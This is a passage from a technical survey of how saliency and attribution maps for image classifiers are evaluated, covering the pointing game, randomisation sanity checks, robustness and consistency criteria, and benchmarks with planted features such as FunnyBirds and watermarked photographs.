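Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, criticise the pointing game because classifiers are known to use context as well as the labelled object. When a classifier relies on context, the pointing game can mark a faithful map as wrong, as it would a map that highlights the snow in the husky image.

The original paper contains less contrived examples. In one photograph the map for "sink" peaks on the faucet, and in another the map for "skis" peaks on the ski poles. Zhang and colleagues present both as failures, and write that the network "falsely focuses" on the faucet because faucets and sinks so often appear together. But a network trained on such photographs may well have learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, in which case the map is right. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers accept a map for "father"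 that concentrates on the child, and conclude that the classifier associates fathers with the presence of a child, although the pointing game would have counted that map as a miss too.

The opposite error is to reward an unfaithful map that always marks the object. It would score a hit on the husky even though the classifier ignored the animal. On a set of brain scans, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that LayerCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, had the best pointing-game score of the eight existing methods they tested. They then replaced the weights in the classifier's final layer with random numbers, which destroyed its ability to classify. LayerCAM's maps barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the old and new maps. Its good score is therefore poor evidence that the maps show what the classifier had learned.

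### Always pointing at the centre

The simplest unfaithful map marks the middle of every photograph. Zhang and colleagues used it as a control on two datasets, PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO, whose images are more crowded. They also reported scores for a difficult subset, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. In *Ablation Path Saliency*, Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) repeated the control on 1,000 images from each dataset. The table gives the hit rates, in per cent, for the control and the best-scoring map in each comparison.

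| Photographs | Centre, 2016 | Best map, 2016 | Centre, 2022 | Grad-CAM, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, all | 69.5 | 85.1 | 70.9 | 90.5 |
| VOC, difficult | 42.6 | 72.3 | 41.9 | 80.4 |
| COCO, all | 27.7 | 53.8 | 26.0 | 57.1 |
| COCO, difficult | 19.4 | 48.3 | 15.4 | 49.2 |

*CAMERAS* (2021) reports nearly the same figures for always pointing at the centre of the image, 69.6% on VOC and 27.8% on COCO. A method may therefore score 70% on VOC without identifying anything in the image. In the 2016 comparison, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, scored 68.1% on one of the networks, slightly below the centre control.

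Pointing at the centre of the image scores well because photographers tend to put their subject there. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) describes the same problem in research on predicting where people look, where a method can appear accurate just by favouring the middle. Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, noted the "surprisingly high accuracy" of the centre and devised a stricter game. They keep the part of the map that holds a chosen percentage of its energy, and count a hit only if all of that part lies inside the box. This is harder for a scattered map, but a single dot in the middle still passes as often as before.

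Post-processing can also build knowledge of where objects usually are into a method. One version of Sagemüller and Verdier's method scored 52.4% on 100 VOC images, far below the 71.4% scored by always pointing at the centre, because its smoothing tended to push the maximum to the edge of the picture. Suppressing the borders of the maps raised the score to 76.4%. This was a reasonable fix for a known defect, but it used no information about the classifier and would help any method whose stray peaks fall near the edge.

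### What a good score supports

Sagemüller and Verdier concede that the misses may be the most informative cases, since they can reveal a classifier that relies on the background. They still use the game, arguing that high scores for existing methods are some indication that the classifier bases its decisions largely on the objects.

A score, like a single map, depends on both the classifier and the attribution method. Agreement between different methods helps to separate the two. Grad-CAM uses signals inside the network, while RISE hides random parts of the image and measures how the output changes. On the difficult VOC photographs they score 82.3% and 78.8%, about twice the score from always pointing at the centre. Two such different procedures are unlikely to keep pointing to small objects that the classifier did not use.

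This argument works only for methods that clearly outscore the centre baseline and whose maps change when the classifier does, so LayerCAM's score on the brain scans adds little to it. It also concerns the classifier's habits over a whole dataset, so we cannot use it to determine whether a particular miss comes from a bad map or from a classifier that used the background. It therefore does not justify ranking one good method above another by a few points. Sagemüller and Verdier's own method does worse than Grad-CAM, and they suggest this could be because it is more sensitive to odd behaviour in the classifier. That may be true, but the same could be said of any low-scoring method.

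A second test can help show why a map misses the object. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) pairs the pointing game with a test of whether the marked regions matter to the classifier. A map that misses the object but passes this other test suggests that the classifier has learned an effective but unexpected cue. This inference requires the second test to be sound, and the tests used for this purpose are usually related to deletion.

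### Grids of photographs

Another response is to build images for which the premise is more likely to be true. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) arranges nine photographs from nine different classes in a 3×3 grid. The score for a class such as "husky" is the share of the map's positive values that falls in that class's photograph. A perfect map scores 1 and an evenly spread one scores 1/9. The test uses photographs that the model classifies confidently when shown individually, because otherwise there may be no evidence to find.

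The whole photograph is now the target, so a map that faithfully marks the snow around the husky no longer counts as wrong. But the test is still valid only if the other eight photographs contain no evidence for "husky". Rao and colleagues show a grid in which this condition fails. It contains two kinds of dog, and the model classifies each correctly on its own. In the grid, however, the features of one dog influence the score for the other, so a map that marks both may be faithful and still score lower.

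Their solution, called DiFull, rewires the network so that each photograph passes through the image-processing layers separately and gets its own final classifier. The other photographs cannot affect that classifier's score, so any attribution outside the right photograph must be an error. To test attribution methods, they put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners of a 2×2 grid. Grad-CAM had localised well on ordinary grids, but here it marked both photographs, although only one had influenced the score, because it averages its signals over the whole grid.

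Plain gradients did the reverse. On ordinary grids they were scattered almost as much outside the right photograph as inside it, but under DiFull they were nearly perfect. However, a disconnected photograph has a gradient of zero whatever the network has learned, so gradients would pass this test even on a network with random weights. DiFull can therefore prove that a method makes a certain kind of mistake, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method explains the network correctly.

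Rao and colleagues also found that part of Grad-CAM's usual lead comes from an uneven comparison. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last stage of the network, whereas Integrated Gradients traces the answer back to the pixels. When both were applied at the last stage, the two methods localised about equally well.

Grid tests rest on a safer premise, but they have serious limitations. Nobody uses a 2×2 collage or a rewired network in practice, so evaluators have to assume that a method behaves similarly on ordinary photographs. Scores from grids of different sizes are not comparable, since a random map gets 0.25 on a 2×2 grid and 0.11 on a 3×3 grid, and *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found the larger grids harder for every method. The biggest limitation is that the tests do not measure where a map points within the correct photograph,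 so a map of the snow would get the same score as a map of the dog.

### Gliomas and meningiomas

The premise matters most for medical scans, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues encountered a case where it may well be false. Grad-CAM multiplies each of the network's internal feature maps by a single weight. Their method, SVD-Fusion CAM, lets the weight vary across the image and combines a coarse layer of the network with a finer one. They tested it on 859 MRI slices showing three kinds of brain tumour, using a classifier that was 97.9% accurate.

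| | Glioma | Meningioma | Pituitary tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the image | 3.86% | 4.66% | 1.41% |
| Cells covered in the coarse layer | 2.47 | 2.98 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM, hits | 9.4% | 46.9% | 1.3% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, hits | 23.6% | 75.1% | 27.7% |

The coarse layer has only 8×8 cells, and the average pituitary tumour is smaller than one cell, so the peak of an enlarged map can easily miss the tumour even when the explanation is faithful. Adding the finer layer raised the new method's hit rate on these tumours from 7.3% to 27.7%.

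Size cannot explain the low score for gliomas, which are nearly as large as meningiomas but get less than a third as many hits. The researchers think the difference comes from the evidence the classifier uses. Meningiomas have sharp edges, so the evidence mostly falls inside the outline. Gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue, and the classifier may be responding to swelling or displaced tissue outside the outline. The pointing game would count a map that showed this as a miss, even though the map would be faithful to the classifier.

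This is a plausible reading, but they did not test it. The maps may be worse for gliomas, or the classifier may be using clues that have nothing to do with the disease. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work on another set of brain scans, in which the tumour type could be predicted from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice.

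Akter and colleagues trained one classifier normally on those scans and another with an added incentive to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when the image is flipped or cropped. The incentive raised the pointing-game score from 27.2% to 36.0% and the share of energy inside the tumour from 11.2% to 18.0%. On the faithfulness tests, insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third test, which removes whole regions, stayed at 0.57. These differences are small and come from a single random seed, so they are weak evidence of any change in faithfulness, and they don't support the idea that better localisation improved it.

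SVD-Fusion CAM shows a similar split. Adding the finer layer raised its overall hit rate from 25.8% to 43.3%, but its deletion score worsened from 0.453 to 0.510 and its insertion score barely changed. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the worse deletion score to the test itself, because removing scattered pixels from a scan produces an image unlike anything in the training data. They may be right, since blacked-out patches badly disrupted the breast MRI classifier that Poolpol and colleagues studied. But then no independent measure confirms that the higher hit rate reflects a more faithful explanation.

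They suggest that, in clinical use, a doctor should review a case when the map is concentrated far from the relevant region. This is a sensible precaution, since the doctor need not know whether the map or the classifier is wrong. The rule would need a looser criterion than the pointing game, though, because even the best map missed the tumour in 76% of the glioma scans.

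## Randomised weights and small input changes: when should an explanation change?

LayerCAM's maps of brain scans barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random numbers. This check is a short version of a test that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reasoned that if a map shows what a network has learned, it must change when that learning is erased. The test needs no outline of the object and no replacement value, because it alters the network and leaves the image unchanged.

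### Two ways to ruin a classifier

Weight randomisation works like this:

1. Compute the attribution map for a photograph on the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map for the same photograph again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random, computing a new map at each stage.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

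In a variant, the researchers randomised a single layer and left all the others as they were.

Label randomisation instead breaks the link between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. It could do this only by memorising, so it did no better than guessing on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the correct diagnoses, those explanations could not show what connects a scan with its correct diagnosis.

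The researchers randomised the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages. They also ran both tests on small networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map. The maps from both methods stayed nearly the same however much of the network was randomised, and Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

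The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. With signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but without them it stayed high. The outline of a bird remained visible in the unsigned maps after several stages of randomisation.

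Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a routine that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no classifier and no training data, yet its output looked strikingly like a Guided Backprop map. A viewer who sees a crisp beak and wing in such a map may conclude that the network recognised the bird by them, even though an edge detector could produce much the same picture.

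This can happen in a very simple network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, keeps the positive responses and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel then depends on the filter's weights and on which of the nearby responses were positive. In a uniform area that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern differs, so the edge tends to show up in the map even if the weights are random. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients also preserves the picture by multiplying gradients by the pixel values. The background of an MNIST digit is zero, so the map is zero there whatever the network has learned.

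### When the random network should give the same map

Treating an unchanged map as a failure assumes that a random network should produce a visibly different one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute this in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map for a trained network should mark the digit. An untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit, and then faithful maps for the two networks would look alike. Yona and Greenfeld suspect something similar happens with ImageNet photographs that show one centred object.

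In their terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to compare the maps. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on something that a random one would not single out, and tried plain gradients and Guided Backprop on them:

- They deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell complete digits from damaged ones. On complete digits, its Guided Backprop maps differed clearly from those of a random network.
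- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy, and the maps marked whichever object mattered.
- They placed two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a fixed group of five classes. Both methods marked only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for the random one.

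Guided Backprop and plain gradients passed each time. The evidence is example maps judged by eye, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on the network. These examples don't show that it is informative about ordinary photographs. If a Guided Backprop map of a lone bird looks the same for a trained and a random network, that map cannot help anyone debug the trained one, regardless of how the method behaves on images of espressos and baboons.

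The result also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised the weights of three models that locate and name objects in photographs. They rated how much the maps changed, with higher scores for larger changes. Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients both scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on an older detector called SSD. On Faster R-CNN, Guided Backprop scored 1 and Integrated Gradients 5. These are subjective ratings of 15 detections, but Guided Backprop's score on EfficientDet-D0 has a simple explanation. Guided Backprop differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, units that pass on positive signals and block negative ones. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backprop gives the same result as the plain gradient there.

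### Noise and half-random networks

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation do badly under weight randomisation. But when the researchers blurred the regions that each method ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, those two methods clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. This doesn't settle which test is wrong, since blurring has its own problems, as the researchers acknowledge. Their other two arguments are stronger because they don't rely on blurring.

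One concerns the similarity measure. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor shrinks to C / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C), which is close to zero. A method that returned fresh noise each time would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of their advantage in the test may come from that rather than from any sensitivity to the weights.

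The other argument is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whether or not its weights are random, so a faithful map must leave the lake unmarked both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. If one group of signals is at least ten times stronger than another group of the same size, and random weights give the strong group a positive total, the chance that the weak group outweighs it is at most about 3%, according to the formula of Binder and colleagues. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, many class scores stayed close to their old values and the maps hardly changed, which is the correct result for a network that still behaves much as before.

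Part of LayerCAM's similarity on the brain scans may have the same cause, because that experiment randomised only the last layer. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has an effect, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

Other similarity measures can err in the opposite direction from SSIM. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer with a built-in explanation map, compared that map before and after full randomisation. The overlap between the top tenth of the patches in each map fell to 0.109, about what chance would give, but the cosine similarity was 0.963, which looks like a failure of the randomisation test. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, suppose two maps of ten patches each have one patch that scores 1.5 and nine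 that score 1. If the highest-scoring patch is different in each map, their cosine similarity is still 0.98.

The original experiment had this problem too. Under SSIM on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backprop's did, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing and Guided Backprop as failing. Researchers have since chosen measures with this criticism in mind. For example, *Playing the network backward* uses rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions instead of SSIM.

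### Two repairs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two new versions of the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The smooth version reduces the advantage the test gives to noisy maps. It adds slight noise to the photograph 50 times and averages the resulting maps before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. It also randomises from the layer nearest the pixels upwards, so that intact lower layers cannot preserve the old structure. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, while Guided Backprop's score barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounts for just a small part of the differences.

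The efficient version does without a similarity measure. It randomises the whole network at once and computes

(H_after − H_before) / H_before,

where H is the entropy of the map's values, a measure of how evenly they spread over a set of bins. A good method should produce a more disordered map for a random network, so a higher result is better. This replaces one assumption with another, that a faithful explanation of a random network looks disordered. The argument about MNIST digits applies here too, since an untrained network may respond to the digit in an orderly way.

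The new versions of the test produced different rankings. The efficient version reversed the 2018 order, placing Guided Backprop above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. It usually ranked random maps lower than the original test had, but in some settings Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random maps. No method was best across all the networks and datasets.

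Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests were by checking whether scores and rankings stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. In all 16 combinations of task and methods, one of the new versions was the most reliable. The best reliability scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and many of the gains over the original test were within the margin of error.

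Every method they tested, including Guided Backprop, changed to some degree under randomisation and so passed the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend. But the test is easy to pass. Even a program that generated a random map, using the network's weights as the seed, would do so. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the test as necessary but not sufficient. A failure can be much more informative. If a researcher randomises the whole network, uses a task on which trained and random networks should rely on different features, and finds no change in the map under several similarity measures, then the map cannot show what the network learned about that task.

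### Random controls for newer methods

Researchers now apply the same idea to explanations other than attribution maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a method that extracts "concepts", visual patterns that recur in a network's internal signals. The method still found concepts in a ResNet-50 with random weights, but they were mainly based on colour. This result is more useful than a pass or a fail because it shows which concepts the method finds even when the network has learned nothing. Finding a colour concept in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network learned it.

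*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains a vision transformer's answers by the contributions of an object's parts and pairs of parts. Randomising only the stored patterns that represent the classes cut accuracy on bird species from 92.0% to 1.5%, and the rank correlation between old and new contributions fell from 1 to 0. However, the method was almost certain to pass this test, because its contributions add up to the class score almost exactly and so had to change when the score did. The test is more informative for methods without such a guarantee.

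*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shows why it matters which layers researchers randomise. The method marks the regions that make two inputs similar or different in a network's internal representation. When the researchers randomised the layers cumulatively, starting from either end of the network, correlations with the original map never exceeded 0.30. When they randomised only the fourth layer, the correlation was 0.92. The correlation does not show whether that layer matters little for the distance between the inputs or the method is insensitive to it.

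The most troubling results concern sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite another network's internal signals as combinations of a few "features" from a list of thousands, in the hope that each feature stands for a recognisable concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the signals of language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and of copies with randomised weights. Another language model then described each feature and used the description to judge which pieces of text activated it. In many settings, it scored about the same for the trained models and the random copies. However, features became more abstract in the later layers of trained models, while those in random copies mostly kept responding to single words or word fragments. Features could therefore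 score highly even if they reflected only the text and nothing the model had learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder instead and left the language model unchanged. Their partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies a similar control to two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The trained autoencoders reproduced the networks' signals better than the random controls did, and with fewer active features. In one layer of DINOv2, the random control left 18.5% of the variation unexplained and used 1,177 of its 6,144 features at a time. Because the vision networks themselves were not randomised, this control can show whether training the autoencoder helped, but not whether its features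 reflect what the vision network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical test based on random controls. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. A researcher applies an interpretability method to many randomised copies of a network and counts how often the explanation fits a copy as well as it fits the trained network. If this happens often, the explanation is probably an artefact. The test replaces an arbitrary cut-off with a comparison, but the result still depends on how the researcher randomises the copies.

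### Small changes to the photograph

Robustness metrics, by contrast, require that a map barely change when the photograph barely changes. This requirement is reasonable when the change makes no difference to the network. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, cite an experiment in which a constant shift in the input left the predictions identical but altered several methods' maps.

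In other cases the demand assumes that the network's reasoning is stable, which it often isn't. Researchers can change a classifier's answer completely with alterations too small for a person to notice. A map that stayed the same would hide this weakness, and a faithful map would score worse for showing it. Robustness metrics commonly require the network's output to stay about the same, but this doesn't ensure that its reasoning does.

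Suppose a model outputs the larger of two pixel values, f = max(a, b). With a = 1.00 and b = 0.99, the output is 1.00 and depends entirely on a. If b rises to 1.01, the output is 1.01 and depends entirely on b. The output has changed by only 0.01, yet the gradient map correctly switches from a to b. A map that always gave both pixels equal scores would be stable but would never show which one set the output. Many convolutional networks use this operation in max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring signals.

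Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, report a similar warning from research on text classifiers, where it is risky for a faithfulness metric to assume that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Instability still matters to users, since a map that holds for only one exact photograph is a poor guide to the next, but the network may need fixing rather than the explanation method.

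An explanation method can also be stable without explaining anything. For example, a map that always marks the centre of the image is perfectly stable, but it would fail the randomisation test. Fresh random noise would pass that test but would not be stable. Requiring a method to pass both tests rules out these two crude cases, and Schuster and Boge base their proposal on such a combination.

### When methods agree

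Schuster and Boge want two kinds of consistency. Each method should give similar explanations for similar inputs or models and different explanations for different ones. Different methods with the same goal should then agree about the same model or prediction, and should not agree when they are explaining different ones. In symbols, if X(z) and Y(z) are two methods' explanations of a prediction z, agreement means

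d(X(z), φ(Y(z))) < ε,

where φ converts one kind of explanation into the other's format, d measures the distance between them and ε is a tolerance that depends on the context. The idea comes from the philosophy of science: if several methods are prone to different errors, a result they share is unlikely to come from any one of those errors.

It is hard to find methods with different errors. Adebayo and colleagues note that DeepLIFT and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation are mathematically equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input in ReLU networks without constant terms, if the reference image is zero. On such a network, all three methods must agree, so their agreement provides no more evidence than one of them alone. Agreement between methods as different as Grad-CAM and RISE is stronger evidence.

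Disagreement also does not always mean that a method is wrong. In the two-pixel example used for the deletion test, "a matters most" and "b matters most" were both correct, but for different replacement values. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reports a related objection from Neely and colleagues, who argued that scoring a method by its agreement with another assumes that the other is nearly ideal. Schuster and Boge avoid this assumption by not treating any method as the standard, but their approach cannot detect an error that all the methods share.

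Deciding which models count as similar is another weak point. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing the models' outputs, though they allow that a finer comparison may sometimes be necessary. But the snow detector and a classifier that recognises the animals can give identical outputs. They would then count as similar and should get similar explanations, so a method that correctly marked snow for one and fur for the other would fail the criterion.

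Schuster and Boge concede that consistency does not guarantee correctness. They present it as a minimum requirement, and in most cases the only one available, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Their conceptual paper includes no experiments. They write that benchmarks with known correct explanations should be used to test how closely consistency is related to correctness.

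## Test data with a planted answer

Schuster and Boge want benchmarks with known correct explanations, but photographs come with no record of what a classifier used. Researchers therefore build such benchmarks by rendering images or by adding marks to real photographs. They choose which features reveal the label, so they can check whether an attribution map highlights those features.

This approach makes two assumptions. The first is that the trained model uses the features its designer intended, because otherwise a map that marks those features is wrong. The second is that methods that succeed on the test images also succeed on natural images, which are the ones people want explained.

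### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) defines 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, drawn at random from 2,592 possible combinations. Lighting, viewpoint and background objects vary from image to image.

The software can draw the same bird without its beak, so removing it leaves no black patch and needs no replacement value. A beakless bird would still be unlike the training data if that data contained only whole birds, so the researchers removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images. They counted every species that fitted the remaining parts as correct.

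To score a map, they add up its values within each part of the bird. A part counts as important if its share of the total exceeds a threshold. The final score is the average of three others, each between 0 and 1:

- Completeness rewards a map whose important parts are enough to identify the species. The model should give the same answer when only those parts remain and a different one when they are gone. The map also loses points for marking parts or background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%.
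- Correctness compares the map's values with what happens when the researchers remove one part at a time. It equals (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation between the map's values and the drops in the class score, so 0.5 means no relation.
- Contrastivity uses two other species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird in the image. The map for each species should favour the parts that this species shares.

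The table gives the final scores for five methods on three networks. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Grad-CAM ranked first on VGG16 but well behind Integrated Gradients on the other two networks, so a ranking from one network does not reliably hold for another. LIME's average scores are misleading because they count correctness and contrastivity as zero. Neither measure applies to the version tested, which only marks pixels as important or unimportant. LIME's completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91.

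The best overall score, 0.90, went to BagNet, a network that processes small patches of the image separately and adds up the evidence. Hesse and colleagues suggest that an attribution map suits such a network unusually well.

Every method was weak on correctness. Integrated Gradients scored 0.59 on the ResNet-50, which is a rank correlation of only 0.18. The researchers think that the methods may be bad at ranking parts, or that a map may be too simple a summary of the model. The design of the birds could also contribute, because only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations are used. Four parts are usually enough to identify a species, so removing the fifth may not change the output much, and the "true" ranking of the parts may depend on small and fairly arbitrary differences. The researchers acknowledge that removing one part at a time treats the model as if it processed each part separately.

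Two checks indicated that the networks relied on the birds. With all five bird parts removed from an image, the classifier did no better than chance. For all but one of the networks, at least 99% of background objects had no real effect on the class score.

### Questions about one object

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses rendered scenes of three to ten simple shapes on a plain grey floor. A network answers questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The sphere contains the answer and the floor contains no information, so the explanation map should mark the sphere. Asking about a different shape in the same scene changes the target, which exposes methods that mark the same shapes whatever the question.

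One of their two scores is the share of the map's total that falls on the target, the same calculation as in the energy-based pointing game. For the other, they count the target's pixels, take the same number of the map's highest-scoring pixels, and report how many of those lie on the target. They report each method's best result from ten ways of merging the colour channels, so the scores are closer to a best case than to what a user would get.

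Even here the correct answer is not always clear. For "How many objects are left from the grey cube?", the target could be the cube alone or the cube and everything to its left. Arras and colleagues made several answer keys for such questions. The problem is milder for simple questions, but a network locating the tiny cyan sphere may still have to rule out a large one.

Even when the exact formula behind the data is known, the answer still depends on the reference value, as in the two-pixel example. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated data in which one feature contributes an average of 2 when measured from zero, but an average of 0 when measured from its own mean.

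### Planted marks

Adding marks to real photographs keeps more of their complexity, but makes it harder to know what the model uses. Suppose a cancer centre stamps the time on its X-rays and a general hospital does not. A classifier could learn to diagnose cancer from the stamp or by recognising tumours.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes an experiment with images of dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched their labels. The attribution methods marked the backgrounds. People who saw the maps were unsure whether the model was reliable, but did not reject it outright. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone or both, so the background was not the only possible correct answer for an attribution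 method.

They solved this by making the original content useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels by coin toss, and then altered every image with one of the two labels by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A model that doesn't use the alteration would be right about half the time. The chance of scoring 95% on 200 test images by luck is less than one in 10⁴⁰, so a model with that score must be using the alteration.

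Zhou and colleagues trained 100 such models, and 70% of them passed 95%. The team expected nearly all of the attribution to fall inside the altered region, but no method consistently put it there. The best was SHAP, which credits a feature with its average effect on the output when added to different sets of other features. On average, SHAP put 69% of its attribution in the region. The region covered 40% of the image, so attribution spread evenly over the image would have put 40% there. The methods often did worse on unaltered images, where the model's evidence is the absence of the watermark.

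Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers on three versions of the same cat and dog photographs and tested each classifier on all three. Each score below is the chance that a classifier rates a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph.

| Watermarks in training | Tested on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested on half of each | Tested on none |
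|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The classifier trained with the watermark mostly on dogs did much worse once the watermark no longer correlated with the label, so it had learned the shortcut. The classifier trained with the watermark equally often on cats and dogs was unaffected. However, five attribution methods gave similar maps for both classifiers. Pixels in the area of the watermark received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this relative importance, depending on the method, while whether it had been a shortcut or irrelevant in training explained only 2% to 3%.

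Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly respond to whatever is visually striking in the test image. They also reversed the brightness scale, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and retrained the classifiers. The pictures and the accuracy stayed the same, but Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave the watermark less importance than the same area without the watermark.

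I would expect some of this from the way the methods work.

 

In a classifier that ignores the watermark, positive and negative scores for pixels within it may cancel out, but the researchers took absolute values, which would hide this. Reversing the code also makes a zero reference mean white instead of black, and a pale watermark differs less from white. A user who expects the map to show what the classifier learned would still be misled, because the maps barely differ between a classifier that relies on the watermark and one that does not.

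### Carrying results over to photographs

The other premise is harder to check, because natural photographs have no known correct answer to compare with. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts, and their results hardly changed. This is reassuring about backgrounds and textures, but the cartoon birds still have five clearly separate parts, unlike a wolf in a photograph. Hesse and colleagues recommend using their test alongside benchmarks of natural images.

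Artificial images may also make the test too easy. If methods highlight striking features regardless of what the model has learned, a method can look accurate because the planted feature stands out. Even an edge detector, which uses no information about the network, would probably mark the shapes on a plain grey floor. Running one as a control would show how much of a method's score requires knowledge of the network.

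Zhou and colleagues suggest that people with a particular application test their chosen method before using it to explain the real model. These users would plant a known feature in their own data, train a model that has to use it, and see whether the method finds it. Using their own data makes the test more like the real use, but the shortcut they are looking for may be subtler than the one they planted, so a failure is more informative than a success.

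### A useful input that is unrelated to the class

Suppose the class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model sees two inputs:

x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n,

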